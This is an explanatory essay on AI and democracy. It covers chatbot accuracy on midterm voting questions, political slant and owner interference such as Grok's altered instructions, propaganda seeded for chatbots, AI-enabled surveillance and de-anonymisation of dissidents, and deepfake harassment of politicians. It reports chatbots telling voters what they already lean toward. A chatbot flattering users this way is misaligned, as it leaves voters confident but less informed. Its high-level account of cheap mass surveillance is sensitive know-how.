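The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on reasoned debate between individuals. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they describe a public as people who share a problem, recognise that they share it and act together to solve it. To recognise this, they need something that shows them what the others think, such as a meeting, an election, a poll or a news feed. These also shape the group. A tenant who learns that hundreds of others have had the same problem may join them, and the group's aims may change as its members work together. When AI selects, summarises or invents what people see of each other, it can therefore change which groups form and whether they stay together.

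Farrell and Han leave open whether the effects will be good or bad. AI might help members of a movement find common ground. But a campaign could use it to send a different appeal to each kind of supporter, which might win votes while leaving supporters with little in common.

Polls are one of the main ways a large public learns about itself, and people can fake them too. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a polling firm admitted to inventing survey results in two prominent American races, then called the effort a "short-term social experiment" on misinformation. A fake poll can mislead more efficiently than fake comments because people take a single result to represent everybody.

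People can also mistake real opponents for fake ones. After strikes on data centres of the Russian company Yandex, a claim spread online that the attacks had silenced bots posing as supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement, Germany's AfD and Britain's Reform UK. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity. All three movements have millions of real voters. Someone who believes that most of these supporters are Russian bots has no reason to listen to them or seek a compromise, and will underestimate how many people vote for them.

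## What happens when citizens get political information from chatbots?

A chatbot can shape political views even when nobody has told it to persuade, because people ask it what a candidate stands for or how to register to vote. In 2026 few Americans deliberately asked chatbots for political information, but most saw AI summaries when they searched the web. Most answers were right, but they often failed on the local details voters most need. The companies that build the models, and the governments with power over those companies, can also change what millions of people read.

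### How many people ask?

Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that in August 2026, 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 65% never did, and only 1% preferred to get their news this way.

Fewer people used chatbots for information about the midterm elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a mid-October survey of 5,273 adults, in which 8% said they were doing so. Of these people, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). About 40% of them, or 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

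Another survey, by the National Conference on Citizenship, found that two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. The gap may come from the wording, since "AI" can include the summaries that search engines now place above their links. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Someone who searches for a candidate's name may therefore read an AI-generated answer without choosing to use AI.

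NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, but not for candidates from the MAGA movement. ChatGPT answered that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson called it "a people pleaser." Rafael Batista, who studies AI's effects on society, told NPR that a chatbot may select facts that suit a voter's existing leanings, making the voter more confident without teaching them much.

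### Wrong deadlines and wrong districts

Several organisations tested chatbots on voting questions before the midterms. In June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and checked the answers against official sources (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 16% left out something a voter would need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day. In Spanish, only 55% of answers were accurate and complete.

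The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so these results are probably worse than the national average. They also tested five of the six models through interfaces for software developers, which may lack safeguards built into the public apps.

A larger project for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good took its questions from Google's most common search suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting procedures in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. De la Fuente and colleagues had also found ChatGPT's model much more accurate than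 Claude's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that one of Claude's wrong answers gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

A rough calculation shows what 5.9% could mean. The United States has about 267 million adults. If 8% of them ask chatbots about the election, 40% of those ask how to vote, and each gets one answer, the number who get a misleading one is:

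267 million × 0.08 × 0.40 × 0.059 ≈ 504,000.

Many of these people would notice the mistake or vote anyway. The true figure is probably also lower because ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, made fewer errors than average. But half a million is enough to matter in close races, particularly if the errors mostly affect people who ask in Spanish.

Chatbots had more trouble identifying which races a voter could vote in. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county. About 41% of the guides named the right congressional district, 48% named none, and about 11% named the wrong one, so they told people to consider candidates they couldn't vote for. For one address in Missouri, ChatGPT listed a Senate race that didn't exist.

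Other tests have produced very different failure rates. In States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), the share of answers from ChatGPT and Google with a factual error fell from 7% or 8% in autumn 2025 to zero in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that chatbots' answers about elections failed 90% of the time in a test by the company Forum AI. But Forum AI also counted partisan lean and poor sources as failures, and only 36% of the answers contained a factual error. States United asked simple questions about three states and counted only false statements. Its standard would treat a list as accurate even if it left out half the candidates for governor, and 89% of ChatGPT's lists for that office were incomplete.

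Caution can also make answers less useful. During the study, Google stopped writing summaries for many election questions and showed only links. This prevented false summaries for those questions, but it also removed the advice to visit the state's election website, which more than half of the summaries had included.

### Compared with what?

Newspapers and search engines make mistakes too, so it makes more sense to compare chatbots with them than with a source that is never wrong. In a 2005 study of American local newspapers, the journalism scholar Scott Maier asked people quoted or mentioned in news stories to check them, and they found errors in 61% of the stories. Maier later found that newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of the stories with factual errors. Some of the complaints were about emphasis, however, and some errors, such as a misspelled name, do less harm than others, such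 as a wrong deadline.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union report, found at least one significant problem in 45% of chatbots' answers to questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The most common problem was sourcing, such as crediting a broadcaster with something it hadn't reported, which affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, and some answers had both kinds of problem. Google's Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing.

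Broadcasters compete with chatbots for an audience, which gives them a reason to judge the chatbots' answers strictly. But the BBC had run a similar test on its own some months earlier, and the assistants had improved by the same kind of standard. EBU and BBC report that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in the BBC's part of the work.

The fairest comparison is to ask chatbots and search engines the same questions. In July 2026 journalists at NPR and researchers at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One of the latter, for example, asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six chatbots corrected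 the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. They were less likely than search engines to leave it entirely unchallenged, even though a search engine passed if at least one relevant link on its first page didn't repeat the story. The AI summaries above search results, which are what most people see, did worse than both.

The results of NewsGuard's earlier tests looked worse. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) notes that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. Much of that rise probably came from chatbots answering questions they used to refuse, since a chatbot that refuses to discuss the news makes no errors about it.

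### How slant gets in

Slant can enter a chatbot's answers at four stages, and users can't see most of them.

One influence on a chatbot's political answers is the text its model learns from. According to NPR, a recent study in *Nature* found that models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The same pattern held for other countries with little press freedom. State media make up much of the online text in these countries' languages, so a government can influence a foreign company's model without contacting the company.

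In post-training, which comes next, people or other models rate possible answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like those that score well. If the raters consider one side's arguments more reasonable, the model will learn to favour them too. Researchers at MIT found in 2024 that even reward models trained only to prefer true statements to false ones tended to favour left-leaning political statements, a result the researchers couldn't fully explain.

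Companies also give a chatbot standing instructions, which it receives before each conversation and users normally don't see. Editing them is the quickest way to change the chatbot's politics, since rewriting a paragraph takes minutes and retraining can take weeks.

Finally, chatbots search the web before they answer, and the wording of a voter's question affects which sources they find. Gardner reports that when researchers asked about common attacks on Democratic candidates, the share of citations going to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%, while local news, partisan outlets and social media were cited more.

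### What would a neutral answer be?

In a 2025 study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. They saw most of the models as leaning left on most questions. Democrats also saw this slant, though less strongly than Republicans. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted.

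This measures how fair answers look to Americans, which can differ from how fair they are. If most economists think that rent caps reduce building, a chatbot that reports this will seem to favour landlords. Leaving it out would seem more balanced to tenants, but the person asking would learn less. The midpoint between the parties also shifts whenever either party does, and the middle of American opinion is well to the right of Sweden's.

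Anthropic used a different standard in November 2025. It tested whether models were equally helpful with paired requests that differed only in their politics, such as writing an essay for a policy and writing one against it. It scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%, Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the judge, but it published the materials so that others could repeat it. Equal treatment works better for questions about values, such as how much a tenant's security should count, than for factual questions, where two essays can be equally fluent even if the evidence supports only one side.

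*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, argues that every choice of words and facts favours somebody, and that developers should instead approximate neutrality, for example by presenting several views or stating a bias openly. This seems right, and it makes disclosure more important. The nurse can allow for a slant she knows about, as she does with the landlords' leaflet. But as Batista pointed out to NPR, companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources.

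### Pressure from governments and owners

The Chinese government legally requires chatbots to have a political slant. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values." Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused to answer roughly a third, while the American models refused very few. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers, which are harder to notice than refusals because a reader could easily put them down to the model's ignorance.

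In the United States the pressure is mostly financial. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models must not favour. The order doesn't apply to public chatbots, and a government may reasonably choose its staff's software. But a company that wants federal contracts would rather not maintain two versions of its model, so the order may also affect the chatbot it offers the public. The company will be most careful to avoid the biases that the government has named.

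State officials can use investigations in the same way. That same month, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Such a ranking is an opinion, and the First Amendment would protect a newspaper that printed it. An official who threatened the paper for it would be doing roughly what Holmes objected to.

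A chatbot's owner can change its political answers directly. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers questions on his social network, X. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. That July, Grok's answer to a user gave misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and by the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates. *The New York Times* then put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that its answers to more than half had moved to the right by July.

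Newspaper owners have long interfered with their papers, and few people think this should be a crime. But newspaper editorials are public. The changes to Grok became known because it posts answers publicly and because Musk announced what he was doing. An owner who said nothing could have made the same changes to a private chatbot with much less risk of discovery.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

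Outsiders can also try to influence the answers by filling the web with pages for chatbots to find. A Russian network of sites called Pravda published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, although few people read them. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

Later evidence suggests that the effect is small. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions about Russian claims. Of 416 answers, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% mentioned a Pravda site, often to say it was unreliable. NewsGuard had asked about claims that the Pravda network itself promoted, and a chatbot is more likely to find few other sources on such claims. In the NPR test, AI answers cited state-controlled media about as often as search engines linked to them.

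Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots turn to such sites mainly when no reliable source has covered the question. These gaps are much more common in local politics than in national politics. Schaul and Duncan found that ChatGPT had put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district because it relied on a website with largely AI-generated content. The site's owner, who called himself "just a guy with a laptop," was surprised and corrected the page. He had misled ChatGPT by accident, and a campaign could probably do the same deliberately.

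Good information can fill the same gaps, but someone has to write it first. The researcher Morgan Wack told NPR that models do much better on such questions once fact-checking articles have entered their training data.

### Who pays for the reporting?

Chatbots and AI summaries depend on news sites that they may be putting out of business. In Gardner's data, local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of all citations, more than the national press. These outlets earn money when readers visit, see advertisements and perhaps subscribe.

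*Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) tracked the browsing of about 900 American adults in March 2025. When a search produced an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time, compared with 15% without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary only 1% of the time. If people in the nurse's city made 10,000 searches about the rent cap, adding a summary to every search would cut visits to other sites from about 1,500 to about 900. This estimate probably overstates the effect, because Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer can settle, and fewer people would have clicked on those results anyway.

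Publishers' own records also show a large fall in traffic from Google. The Reuters Institute reported in January 2026 that Google sent 33% less traffic to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, and 38% less in the United States. Google disputes that its AI summaries are to blame and says the total number of clicks it sends to websites has been fairly stable. Some of the decline may be due to people moving to video and social media.

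AI companies pay some publishers directly. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. But an AI company has little reason to negotiate with a small-town paper, which may be the only outlet that sends a reporter to council meetings. Meghan Rubado and Jay Jennings found that where California newspapers had cut their staff sharply, mayoral elections became less competitive. If the paper in the nurse's city closed, her chatbot would still answer questions about the rent cap, but it would have to rely more on the landlords' association, the tenants' group and sites like the one in Georgia.

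### One adviser for everyone

A majority loses much of the advantage Condorcet described when voters rely on the same source, and a popular chatbot could become such a source. About 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, far more than use any other chatbot. It may not help much if some voters switch to other chatbots, because models learn from similar text. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in 2025. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

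Chatbots' answers to voting questions are less uniform. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, so someone who asked both Claude and ChatGPT for a deadline would often have seen them disagree. A chatbot that tells each user what they want to hear also won't push everyone in the same direction. Such tailored answers are hardly better for democratic discussion than uniform ones, because nobody can publish a correction to thousands of private conversations.

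The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues in *Democracy, Epistemic Agency, and AI* (2023) that democracy needs citizens who can form and revise their own political beliefs, and that AI may weaken both this ability and their trust in it. This worry would remain even if chatbots' answers were accurate, because someone who lets a chatbot find the sources, weigh them and write the conclusion has done none of the work that Mill thought kept an opinion alive.

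Citizens have always borrowed conclusions from parties, unions and newspapers, as Lippmann and Dahl both recognised, so relying on chatbots is a worry only if they replace more of a person's judgement than these sources do. Experimental results are mixed. Before and after the 2024 British election, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had people look into political issues with either a chatbot or an ordinary web search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. But Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) found that people who used a chatbot to learn about practical subjects, such as growing vegetables, felt they had learned less than people who used web links, and wrote less substantial and less original advice afterwards. A voter who learned about a policy from a chatbot could thus have the right facts and still be less able to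 argue about it than one who had searched the web.

Neither experiment shows what happens to someone who relies on a chatbot for ten years. For now, users seem not to trust chatbots completely. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they see inaccurate information there at least sometimes, although they can report only the errors they notice.

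## How can AI make political speech dangerous for the speaker?

A government that wants to punish its critics has to find them first. Until recently, people had to read the letters and listen to the calls, which limited how many people a government could watch. AI removes most of that limit. It also lets private individuals harass a politician or journalist with very little effort. People who feel watched tend to say less, though much of the best evidence comes from cases where AI played little or no part.

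### The falling cost of watching

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informants, together roughly one for every 60 people in the country.

Suppose a government today wants to read everything that the residents of a city of one million write online, and that they write five million posts and messages a day. At ten seconds each, human readers would need nearly 14,000 hours, a day's work for more than 1,700 people. A small language model might use 100 tokens (fragments of words) to read and classify one post. At ten cents per million tokens, a day's reading would cost:

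5,000,000 × 100 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 = $50.

Computers could search for banned words long before language models existed, but people learned to avoid those words. A language model can often detect what a writer only hints at. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese collection of 133,000 texts, assembled to train a language model to flag sensitive material. One text was a complaint about police officers who extort business owners. Another used the proverb "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter" to suggest that power doesn't last, which a list of banned words would be unlikely to catch.

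### From a post to a penalty

In the town debating a power station, an engineer knew that the river runs too low in dry summers and would have lost her job for saying so. Suppose she writes about it online under an invented name, and officials who want the plant built try to find out who she is.

Officials begin by collecting posts. Anyone can copy public posts, but officials need help from a platform or internet provider to get private messages, and a law can compel that help. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), Freedom House's latest annual survey of internet freedom, reports that Iranians who bought "Internet Pro" access to the global internet this year had to consent to surveillance.

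Next the officials need a name. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as where each person lived and what they earned. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. In 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues matched pseudonymous accounts to named people. In one test their system found about two-thirds of the users, and nine in ten of its matches were correct. These users had linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links, so someone who has always been careful may be harder to find. But the engineer's posts show that she knows the plant's cooling system, and few people do.

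Face recognition can identify people in a crowd, especially when officials link it to other records. Passengers on the Moscow metro can pay with their faces. Police have used this payment system to identify people who took part in earlier protests, according to Tech Policy Press's *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*.

The officials then have the system score each person, for instance on how likely she is to be organising a protest, and look more closely at anyone who scores above a threshold they choose. They can change the criteria at any time and rerun the system on everything they have stored, so a remark that was safe five years ago can count against its author today.

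Finally, officials act on the score. They might arrest the engineer, tell her employer, or cancel her visa if she is a foreigner. They might also have the platform hide her posts, and she may never find out why nobody replied.

### Most of the people flagged are harmless

Suppose that 1,000 of the city's million residents organise protests. A system catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 990 organisers and 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 other people, or 10,980 in total. The share who are organisers is:

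990 / 10,980 = 0.09, or 9%.

The system sounds 99% accurate, but it is wrong about ten of every eleven people it flags.

The mistakes won't be spread evenly across the population. Suppose that 50,000 harmless residents discuss the protests online, and that they receive 9,000 of the 9,990 wrong flags because their posts resemble the organisers'. Their risk of being wrongly flagged is 9,000 / 50,000, or 18%. The remaining 949,000 harmless residents share 990 wrong flags, a risk of about 0.1%. A harmless resident can therefore make herself much safer by avoiding the subject. Even if only one flag in a hundred leads to somebody losing a job, that risk may be enough to keep her quiet.

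Officials can ask human reviewers to check the flags. If the reviewers cleared 95% of the harmless residents and kept 95% of the organisers, about 500 harmless people and 940 organisers would remain flagged, making organisers 65% of the total. This helps only if the reviewers want to clear people. A government that wants everyone to keep quiet loses little by arresting the wrong person, because the neighbours still hear about the arrest.

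Greater accuracy doesn't help the people a government is looking for, even when it has no right to punish them. If organising a protest is lawful, a system that identified organisers perfectly would spare the bystanders but still expose all 1,000 organisers.

### Censorship and protest policing in China

In a 2013 study, King, Pan and Roberts found that Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might lead to street protests.

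*The Party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian security think tank ASPI, describes how the Chinese government now uses language models and other AI systems to automate censorship, extend surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. ASPI found AI in use from policing to the courts. It also tested Chinese models on 200 politically sensitive images and found censorship at several layers of the systems. Chinese internet users have often got past word filters by posting pictures of text, but this will work less well as models get better at reading text in images.

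Chinese officials may also want to watch people abroad. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a ChatGPT user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted help planning a tool to scan X, Facebook and other foreign platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built it.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether face recognition reduces protest in China. The study used data on 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. It found that local authorities bought more face recognition after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest.

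A before-and-after comparison could mislead, because police might buy cameras just as a wave of protest is about to fade anyway. Beraja and colleagues therefore also used the weather, which police can't influence. Weather that makes protests more likely had less effect where the authorities had bought more AI. This is good evidence that the technology matters. But the data on unrest came from news reports, so if censorship improved at the same time, some of the apparent decline could reflect protests that nobody reported.

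### Repression without much AI

AI is only one part of a wider decline in internet freedom, which Vesteinsson reports fell for the sixteenth year in a row. Between June 2025 and May 2026, conditions got worse in 16 of 38 countries and better in 8. Freedom House paused its coverage of another 34 countries, so these counts don't describe the whole world.

Governments have done much of the worst harm to political speakers without needing AI. After protests in January 2026, Iran's authorities killed thousands of people and imprisoned around 50,000, some of whom had only posted on social media. The authorities later cut most of the population off from the internet for about 88 days.

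Officials can use a law against AI fakes to punish speech. In May 2026, authorities in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí detained two online journalists under such a law, although it has an exception for journalism. According to Vesteinsson, they were apparently detained for covering a video in which gang members called the governor corrupt. The governor dismissed the video as an AI fake. A politician who calls a recording fake usually needs voters to believe the claim, but here the police could arrest people who reported on the recording.

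### Foreign students in the United States

On 6 March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of sympathy with Hamas, the Palestinian group that attacked Israel in October 2023. The initiative was named "Catch and Revoke". Officials also planned to search internal databases, news reports and lawsuits filed by Jewish students, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students*. Three weeks later Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he might have revoked more than 300 visas.

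It is unclear how much of this work AI did. The most detailed account, in the federal case *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (N.D. Cal. 2026), describes human analysts. Peter Hatch, a senior official in Homeland Security Investigations, testified that most of the names his team reviewed came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. From a list of more than 5,000 people, the team wrote reports on 100 to 200 and referred 10 to 50 to the State Department.

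One report was about Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University. The analysts found no criminal history. They attached an article she had co-written for the student newspaper. The article criticised the university for rejecting resolutions that urged it to recognise a genocide in Gaza and sell its investments in Israeli companies. Agents arrested her that month.

The government denies punishing opinions. John Armstrong, a senior State Department official, testified that the department had no policy of revoking visas over protected speech. Rubio argued that nobody has a right to a student visa, and that he could revoke one if he learned something about the holder that would have led him to refuse it. *‘Catch and Revoke’ Program Takes Off*, by the law firm Jackson Lewis, notes that the government describes the programme as a national security measure. Countries have wide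 discretion over whom they admit, and funding a terrorist group is a crime. But Armstrong also testified that, in his opinion, a call to limit military aid to Israel could count against a visa holder. Many American citizens, including members of Congress, support limiting that aid.

Two federal judges have ruled against the government. In September 2025, Judge William Young in Boston found that officials had targeted pro-Palestinian speech to chill it. In January 2026 he limited the remedy to members of the organisations that had sued, according to AIP's *International students and freedom of speech, 2*. The Knight First Amendment Institute lists a late-October government filing in the appeal. In August 2026, Judge Noël Wise in California held that the deportation and visa provisions are unconstitutional when officials apply them to protected speech.

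In other cases, judges have ruled both for and against the government. Inside Higher Ed reports that a judge threw out a challenge to a rule that makes student visa applicants unlock their social media accounts for review. In July 2026 another judge temporarily blocked a policy that allowed officials to deny or revoke visas over work such as fact-checking and misinformation research, according to EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers*.

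A court may yet examine the use of AI directly. Three labour unions allege that the government uses AI to monitor noncitizens' posts for disfavoured views, in a complaint published by EFF (2026), a digital rights group that represents them. EFF reports that a federal judge in New York let the case go forward on 1 October 2026, which means only that the unions may try to prove their claim.

### Do people fall silent?

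Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people stay silent about lawful matters because they fear being watched or punished. Researchers find this effect hard to measure because they can't count the articles that people decided not to write.

The Stanford case offers rare evidence of them, because the government accepted the students' account of what they had done. Noncitizens at *The Stanford Daily* quit, turned down assignments and asked the paper to remove their old articles. A student at another university, known in court as Jane Doe, stopped going to protests and gave up her main social media account. Her only remaining public show of support for the Palestinians was a pair of watermelon earrings, in the colours of the Palestinian flag, which she could easily take off. Wise wrote that "the silence is deafening," according to Associated Press' *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing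 Israel, judge rules* (2026).

Officials referred at most 1% of the people on their list, so evidently far more people were afraid than were punished. But the students were responding to arrests and public threats, whether or not AI was involved, and the agreed facts don't include how many noncitizens didn't change their behavior.

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for a chilling effect in a much larger population. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising before the revelations, but they fell by about 20% afterward and then kept declining. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects had no comparable drop.

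The study wasn't a randomized experiment, so something other than news of the surveillance could explain part of the fall in Wikipedia reading. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing that April may have temporarily raised interest in terrorism. The study also measured reading, not speaking, although people who avoid reading about a subject will have less to say about it.

Elizabeth Stoycheff tested speech more directly in an experiment published in 2016. She reminded some of her 255 participants that the government monitors the internet, then asked whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to speak when they thought most others disagreed with them, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. Surveillance may strengthen the spiral of silence in this way. However, her sample was small, and she measured whether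 people said they would comment, not whether they did.

Repression can also draw attention to the people it is meant to silence. In a 2020 study of Saudi Arabia based on more than 300 million tweets, Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel found that critics whom the government had imprisoned said much less after their release, but their followers criticised the ruling family more than before. Those followers had safety in numbers on a foreign platform. Once a government can easily identify and score every follower, followers may have as much reason for caution as the imprisoned critics.

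### Harassment by private people

Private individuals can also make speech dangerous. In 2018 the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub criticised politicians who had defended men accused of raping and murdering an eight-year-old girl. Someone then put her face into a pornographic video, which spread across the country, and others published her phone number. She later wrote that she had become much more cautious and often censored herself.

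Making such a video no longer takes skill. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, reported more than 35,000 mentions of sexual deepfakes of members of Congress on websites that host them. The deepfakes depicted 25 women and one man. In February 2026 the British government extended a law on sexual images made without consent to cover AI tools, and Vesteinsson reports that the authorities also began investigating X's chatbot, Grok.

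Fake images can carry threats too. In 2025 Caitlin Roper, an Australian campaigner against sexual exploitation, received AI-made pictures of her violent death, and in one of them she was wearing a dress she owned. Strangers could already send written death threats, but the dress suggested that the sender had been studying her. One person can also use a language model to write a thousand different threats and then send them from a thousand accounts, so the victim can't tell whether she has one enemy or many.

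In a 2020 survey for UNESCO, 73% of the women journalists who responded said they had experienced online violence in their work. In response, 30% censored themselves on social media and 20% withdrew from all online interaction. The 901 journalists who took part weren't a random sample, and those with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer. The survey also predates today's AI tools and covers every kind of abuse, so it can't show how many more people AI has driven away.

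Some targets stay in politics. Weeks before the 2022 election to the Northern Ireland Assembly, a fake pornographic video of the candidate Cara Hunter spread on WhatsApp. She stayed in the race and won her seat by 14 votes. But someone who saw what happened to her might well decide never to run for office, and no study of existing politicians would include that person.

### Police and dissidents can use AI too

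Threats also silence politicians, so the police protect political speech by investigating them. In 2025, the US Capitol Police assessed 14,938 threats and other worrying messages directed at members of Congress, their families and staff. An AI system that finds explicit threats for an officer to read is easier to defend than one that looks for unwelcome opinions, because a court can check whether a message was a threat without considering what the government thinks of its author.

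Few angry posts are real threats, so most of the posts that AI flags as threats will be false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if an officer reads the post and closes the file. But officers can also badly misjudge a post without AI. In 2025, police in Tennessee jailed a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme that made light of the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. They said they had taken it for a threat against a local school.

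AI can also hide people a government is looking for. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, the authorities arrested journalists and protesters. A group of news organisations responded by using two AI-generated presenters, "La Chama" and "El Pana", to read the news so no reporter had to appear on screen. Language models can also translate such reports for readers abroad at almost no cost, which matters most to small newsrooms in exile.

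Other tools help people get around censorship. In 2019 researchers at the University of Maryland presented Geneva, a program that tries small changes to internet traffic. It keeps the changes that get past a censor's equipment and combines them into better ones. Geneva found methods that worked in China, India and Kazakhstan. A censor can block a method once it learns of it, but Geneva can then search for another.

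These tools are of little use without an internet connection. During Iran's long shutdown in 2026, the authorities jammed signals from the satellite internet provider Starlink. Vesteinsson reports that a man accused of owning a Starlink terminal died after a violent arrest.

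## Has AI changed the outcome of elections so far?

None of the elections people usually cite shows that AI changed who won. But hardly anyone collected the data that could have shown it, so these elections are also weak evidence that AI made no difference. In the 2026 American midterms, campaigns and their allies spent far more than before on AI-made ads, including deepfakes of opponents. This spending is much better documented than the ads' effects.

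### What would show that AI changed a result?

Suppose the nurse's city rejects the rent cap by 51,000 votes to 49,000. In the week before the vote, a fake recording in which the head of the tenants' group admits that the cap won't work gets 300,000 views. That is 150 times the 2,000-vote margin, so many people would conclude that the recording decided the vote.

But the view count includes people who live elsewhere, people who had already voted, and repeat plays by the same person. Suppose 20,000 of the city's voters heard the recording. It decided the vote only if it made at least 1,000 of them, or 5%, switch sides. If it moved 2%, the cap would still have lost without the recording, by 50,600 votes to 49,400.

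Officials publish the margin, but researchers have to find out how many voters heard the recording and how many changed their vote because of it. Comparing the votes of people who heard it with the votes of people who didn't would be misleading, because opponents of the cap are more likely to follow the accounts that share such a recording. A narrow margin shows only that a small effect would have been enough to change the result. A result that contradicts the polls is even weaker evidence, since polls were often wrong before deepfakes existed.

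### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Slovak law restricts campaigning in the last 48 hours, which made the recording harder to answer. Progressive Slovakia won 18% of the vote and lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, which won 23%.

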